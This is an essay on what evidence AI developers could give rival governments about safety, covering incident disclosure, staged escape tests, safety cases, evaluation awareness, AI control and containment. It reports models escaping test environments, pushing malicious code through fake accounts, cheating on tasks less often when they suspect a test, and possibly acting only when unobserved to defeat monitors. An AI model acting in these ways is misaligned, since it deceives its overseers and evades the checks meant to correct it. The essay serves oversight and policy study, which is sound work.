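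The developer should tell the software's maker about the flaw no later than it tells its own government. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret so they can use them, and a rival will assume this is happening if the flaw stays unfixed. Both sides have grounds for this suspicion, because the United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret, and China requires makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days.

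The fingerprint lets the developer prove later that it hasn't rewritten the file. To prove what one part says without revealing the rest, the developer can divide the file into, say, 1,024 pages and fingerprint each one. It then pairs up the fingerprints and fingerprints each pair, halving the number each round, until one remains after ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). It publishes only that last fingerprint. To prove that a particular page was in the original file, it shows the page and ten other fingerprints, and the other 1,023 pages stay secret. Each page also needs a long random number on it, or a rival could guess a short entry, such as the model's name, and check the guess against the page's fingerprint.

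A developer can still fingerprint a false file, so the rival should compare the times stated in it with records the developer doesn't control, such as those of a cloud company whose servers the model contacted. If the model reached machines in the rival's own country, the rival can use its own logs.

The examiner answers a list of questions that both governments agreed on before any incident, such as whether anyone told the model to leave, whether live monitoring caught it or an engineer happened to look, and whether the same escape still works. The list should be short, because even yes-or-no answers reveal information. Twenty of them could in principle distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), which may be enough to identify the flaw.

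One contained incident is weak evidence that the next will be contained, so the examiner should also stage harmless imitation escapes without telling the developer when. If the monitors catch ten out of ten, the examiner can be 95% confident that they catch at least 74% of such escapes (0.05 to the power 1/10). Catching thirty out of thirty would raise that figure to about 90%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real model would do, but a clever model might try something the examiner hadn't thought of.

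The developer could still cheat by sending the examiner only its best-handled incidents. The examiner should pick cases from the developer's numbered record, including some the developer called trivial.

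## Can good practice reassure a rival while alignment is unsolved?

A neutral examiner might confirm that a developer keeps honest records, catches every staged escape and uses the best known safety methods. A rival government could believe all of this and still be afraid, because those methods may not be good enough. AISI states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

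A rival government has to estimate both how likely the developer is to be competent and how dangerous the work is even when done competently. Safety frameworks, audits and incident records mostly help with the first estimate.

### How far proof of competence can lower the risk

Imagine a government that thinks a competent foreign developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and an incompetent one a 20% chance. If p is its confidence that the developer is competent, then:

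estimated risk = p × 10% + (1 − p) × 20%

If a rival is 50% confident that the developer is competent, its estimate of the risk is 15%. Raising that confidence to 90% lowers the estimate to 11%, and complete certainty lowers it only to 10%. Under Bayes' rule, moving from 50% to 90% takes evidence that a competent developer is nine times as likely to produce as an incompetent one. Evidence that strong is hard to find, and here it lowers the estimated risk by only about a quarter.

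How much the estimated risk falls depends on how well the best methods work. If a competent developer had only a 1% chance of disaster, the same gain in confidence would cut the estimated risk from 10.5% to 2.9%. If that chance were 18%, the estimate would fall only from 19% to 18.2%. Proof of competence is very reassuring in aviation because competent airlines very rarely crash.

A Chinese official who assigns the remaining 10% chance of disaster to a competent American company has no obvious reason to assign less to a competent Chinese one. The overall risk also grows with the number of developers. If five competent developers each had an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 67% for five incompetent ones. The chances are probably not independent, because developers train their models in similar ways. This makes the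 chance of at least one disaster lower than 41%, but it also means that one undiscovered flaw could lead to disaster at several careful companies at once.

### Warnings from Hinton and Christiano

Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano said in Toronto in November 2026 that present alignment methods are inadequate. Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, and Christiano helped develop the standard technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both regard this technique as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping. Hinton compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

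Christiano told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano's shorter-term estimate. Both figures cover the whole field, so neither can be compared with the invented 10% for a single developer.

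These are personal judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. Many researchers think the danger is much smaller. But Christiano is criticising a method he helped to create, and he had just joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. A foreign official who reads OpenAI's safety documents will probably hear about his estimate too.

AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. The institute hopes to help establish best practice, which could later become formal standards. For now, developers have no settled standard to cite as proof that they follow best practice.

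### Safety cases and their assumptions

Developers increasingly answer such doubts with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe inside our company", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A good one lets a critic find the weakest step in the argument.

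A bad safety case can hide serious hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a safety case. An official review found that the people who prepared it had missed serious fire hazards because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after it had flown for decades.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to a safety case for the models the company used at the time. It asks whether a model might deliberately damage an organisation that had given it wide access. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment: faults it already knows about, unknown faults that would appear in many situations, and unknown faults that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind it reasons as follows:

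expected harm = chance that the fault exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Nobody can measure these quantities for an unknown fault, so Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims. The most important is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act without the company's monitors noticing. Several other claims depend on this one, because finding no evidence of plotting is reassuring only if the company would have noticed any plotting that occurred.

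An official who mostly accepts that the models can't act covertly may still worry. Suppose the official is 90% confident of this, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if the models can't act covertly and 20% if they can. The overall estimate is then 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%), and more than two-thirds of it comes from the 10% chance that they can.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, goes through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He agrees that strong covert capabilities are probably absent for now, but disputes several later steps. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe and that monitors would probably catch it at least once. If monitors catch 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, ten attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one catch (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the attempts would not be independent if the model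 acted only when it believed nobody was watching, and it could then escape notice every time. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic did not notice that its models had broken into real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts.

He is equally doubtful about the claim that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. The company lists eight, including a model that copies itself to outside computers and one that plants flaws in its successors. Preparing for listed dangers shows little about how a developer would handle one it hadn't thought of. OpenAI's safety case for its September training run failed for a simpler reason, which was that it relied on the false assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet.

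An outside reviewer can accept a developer's safety conclusion even when the developer's report does not adequately support it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) judged that an earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research in key fields. A foreign government with only the company's report would have had good reason to reject a conclusion that METR believed was right.

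METR's later review of the misalignment argument had tighter limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the August report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Reviewers with this access can judge whether the argument follows from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate.

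### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's list of limitations includes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It can do this without its developer programming it to, unlike the Volkswagen cars that engineers programmed to perform better in emissions tests.

Suppose 95% of well-aligned models pass a test, while a badly aligned model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 95% of the time if it does. An official who starts out 50% confident that a model is well aligned should react to a pass as follows:

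| How often a badly aligned model recognises the test | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| Never | 83% |
| Half the time | 62% |
| Always | 50% |

In the last row the official has learned nothing, even though the model passed and the developer ran the test honestly.

AISI reports that in its pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the figure doesn't show that the results were wrong. Anthropic's stricter measure uses tools that read a model's internal states, and counts a transcript only if signs of awareness are linked to a definite choice by the model. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard, compared with 32–36% for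 three earlier models. Cheema also complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

Another forum post gives a rough idea of the possible effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The writer calls the results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on a single task, with only one added line, picked as the most telling change from an earlier post. But the method takes little work, and a developer could publish such a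 comparison for every important test.

Without one, outsiders will struggle to explain an improvement. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed AISI's July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. If two organisations that worked with the model can't agree on the cause, a foreign ministry is unlikely to be able to determine it.

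In one of its audits, Anthropic selected transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, but conceded that this was "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms" of test awareness. Such awareness can also make behaviour worse, as when Mythos 5 decided that its real targets were simulated. Good results are now weaker evidence than they used to be, though bad results are still a warning whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

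### Anthropic's risk rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It acknowledged that the model's awareness of tests reduced its confidence in its safety assessment. The company's earlier ratings show how its view has changed:

| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment | Main doubt or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
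| October 2025 | Those in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible | This was a trial report |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Errors in training, monitoring, testing and security |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low | Greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low | Greater awareness of being tested |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the third from Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026). In the April report, Anthropic said its monitoring and alignment tests had improved, yet rated the risk higher than before. A developer can therefore become more competent while its work becomes more dangerous, and proof of the improvement won't reassure a rival that notices both.

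A rating of "low" is also hard for a foreign government to use, because Anthropic doesn't attach a probability to it. One official might read it as one in a hundred and another as one in ten thousand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but thinks Anthropic's ratings ultimately rest on judgement. He rejects Anthropic's separate decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

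People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what a developer could usefully show a rival. Each of the four main positions has to account for competition, which gives any developer that promises to stop a reason to break its promise.

### Proving competence anyway

Brundage thinks developers should try to prove that they work safely, and AISI's efforts to establish best practice rest on a similar belief, that better practice reduces risk. In the example, a competent developer is half as likely to cause a disaster as an incompetent one, which is a large gain even if the remaining risk is too high. Many of the failures of 2026 were also basic. AISI left its hacking tests without live monitoring, and Anthropic ran tests without realising that the models could reach the internet. Both organisations could have avoided these mistakes without solving alignment.

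Outsiders can examine this sort of competence inside several rival companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the danger that AI agents working inside them might escape control. METR says that, except where noted, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The study shows that commercial competitors will accept a common examiner, but because all four companies are American, it doesn't show that companies in rival countries would.

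Competition weakens this position relatively little, because a developer can improve its monitoring without promising to stop. But it might use its better safeguards to justify taking more risks. If a competent developer attempts two dangerous projects instead of one, each with an independent 10% chance of disaster, its total risk is 19%, almost as much as an incompetent developer's risk from a single project. A government should therefore ask what a company plans to build as well as how carefully it works.

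### Candour that raises alarm

Honest evidence may frighten a rival more than silence does. Christiano said in his lectures that people who follow the field closely had found recent developments extremely alarming, and that these developments were roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. He was not arguing for secrecy, but if well-informed people are this worried, a government that learns more may become more worried too.

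A candid report can raise a government's confidence in a developer but also make the technology seem more dangerous. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a government is 50% confident that a developer is competent and estimates the risk at 15%. The developer then publishes a thorough report on an escape by one of its models. The government's confidence in the developer rises to 80%, but it also decides that models are harder to control than it had thought, and now puts the risk at 18% with a competent developer and 30% with an incompetent one. Its overall estimate of the risk therefore rises to 20.4% (0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 30%).

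Mowshowitz found some of the August report "rather alarming", but it still improved his opinion of the situation overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit them all. A rival government that started with a more favourable view could easily have come away with a worse one.

This is a weak argument for keeping quiet, since a government that is calm only because it lacks information may panic when it learns the truth. Competition is a greater difficulty. A company that reports its failures may lose customers to one that hides them, and an alarmed government might hurry its own developers in the hope that they will be more careful than the foreign ones. Both problems would shrink if governments required the same disclosures from every developer, since neither arises from candour itself.

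### A halt or binding limits

Some researchers think proof of good practice is the wrong goal because no current proof is good enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine each developer's models, security and management, and a network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The paper also discusses a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, so that a lack of evidence would count against them. According to Constantin, Christiano wants AI companies to immediately stop working on better algorithms.

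The best argument for limits is that a government can check them without understanding alignment. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could look for a forbidden training run even if they couldn't tell whether the model would be safe. A treaty also deals directly with competition, because each side would stop only if the other did. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it feared stopping alone.

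But the proposed thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a factor of 10,000, and today's leading models exceed all of them. Any threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could use a permitted 10²⁵ operations to train a model that once would have needed 9 × 10²⁵. Governments would therefore have to lower the limit regularly, and Miotti and Wasil suggest reviewing it at least once a year.

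A treaty that lets work resume after a successful audit brings back the original problem because, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, tests can't certify that a model is safe. Auditors would have to refuse every application or approve some on disputable evidence. A complete halt would avoid this choice but leave existing models in use. Christiano said the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed development sharply.

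Politics is the most immediate obstacle. China doesn't belong to the existing network of safety institutes, Trump has rejected international control of AI, and each government would worry about secret projects. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Christiano himself expects AI to speed up its own development. Binding limits are probably the only one of the four positions that could remove competitive pressure, but competition is also the main reason governments haven't agreed to them.

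### Proving the ability to detect and stop

A developer might instead show that it can catch and stop a model whose aims it doesn't fully understand. Researchers at Redwood Research call this approach AI control, and design safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to defeat them. After its July incident, AISI similarly wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

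AISI also provided an example when it paused its most dangerous hacking tests and, in August, named the changes it would make before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that it had made the changes and could resume most testing, and described the remaining work. Outsiders can compare what AISI promised with what it did without deciding whether any model is aligned.

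AISI had no customers to lose, however, so its pause is weak evidence about how a company would behave. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September is better evidence, because the company was competing with several others. A developer loses almost nothing by interrupting a training run for an hour, so a rival government can reasonably believe that it would. But a developer that stopped for a year could lose its place in the industry to competitors, so a drill that proves a company can shut a model down doesn't prove that it would leave the model off.

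The approach will also become less reliable if models get better at avoiding detection, so evidence that monitors caught this year's models is a poor guarantee that they will catch next year's. AISI found in its December study that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute had already considered how this might happen in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts.

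### Evidence about present and future models

All four positions have to allow for how quickly evidence about a model goes out of date. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and by 9 November the company had released two upgrades of Mythos. Anthropic also warned in the report that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers train larger ones. In November, four days after publishing evidence that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious, the forum writer peralice was surprised to find that Fable 5.2 had become the exception.

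The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability probably poses little danger of that kind. A failed test can be strong evidence if the model is really trying, but the argument no longer works once a developer trains a model that passes. The developer then has to argue that the model wouldn't use the ability or that safeguards would prevent it, and both claims are much harder to prove.

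A developer may also have a more capable model than the one a foreign government can examine. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company included Model 2 in the risk assessment, but foreign testers could not have examined it themselves.

Evidence about an organisation usually stays relevant for longer than evidence about a model, because the same people and procedures may handle the next model. Even so, Anthropic said in April that the errors it had found posed no significant danger with Mythos Preview, but warned that they reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". A rival satisfied with Anthropic's procedures in April would have needed to see them improve by November.

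### Evidence that keeps its value

**Containment** is valuable because some barriers work whether or not a model is aligned. Copying 2 terabytes of model weights out of a data centre would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, and nearly four and a half hours if the developer physically limited the connection to 1 gigabit a second. An inspector could measure that limit without running the model. The limit wouldn't stop the model from doing harm in other ways, such as sending short commands to outside computers, so the developer would need other barriers too.

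**Speed of shutdown** means little except in comparison with the speed of the danger. A developer that takes 18 minutes to alert a person could interrupt the 27-minute copy, but over a connection of 100 gigabits a second the copy would finish in under three minutes. A rival should therefore ask how long the developer takes to go from the first sign of trouble to a complete stop, and how quickly a model could do irreversible damage. The developer can keep measuring its stopping time, but the time a model needs to do such damage will probably shrink as models improve.

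**Past decisions to delay** show that a developer has acted on bad news when doing so hurt its business. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra will remain a fact however capable later models become. How strongly such a decision counts as evidence depends on how much the company gave up, since a delay hurts a developer with a long lead less than it hurts one whose competitors are a week behind. A change of leadership would also make the record less relevant.

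**Candour about failure** is most convincing when it concerns something outsiders would not have found, such as Anthropic's errors in training Mythos Preview. A developer that reports such faults, and raises its risk estimate when the evidence gets worse, gives a rival some reason to believe its claims that the risk has fallen. Mowshowitz viewed the August report favourably, on the condition that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst of what it knew.
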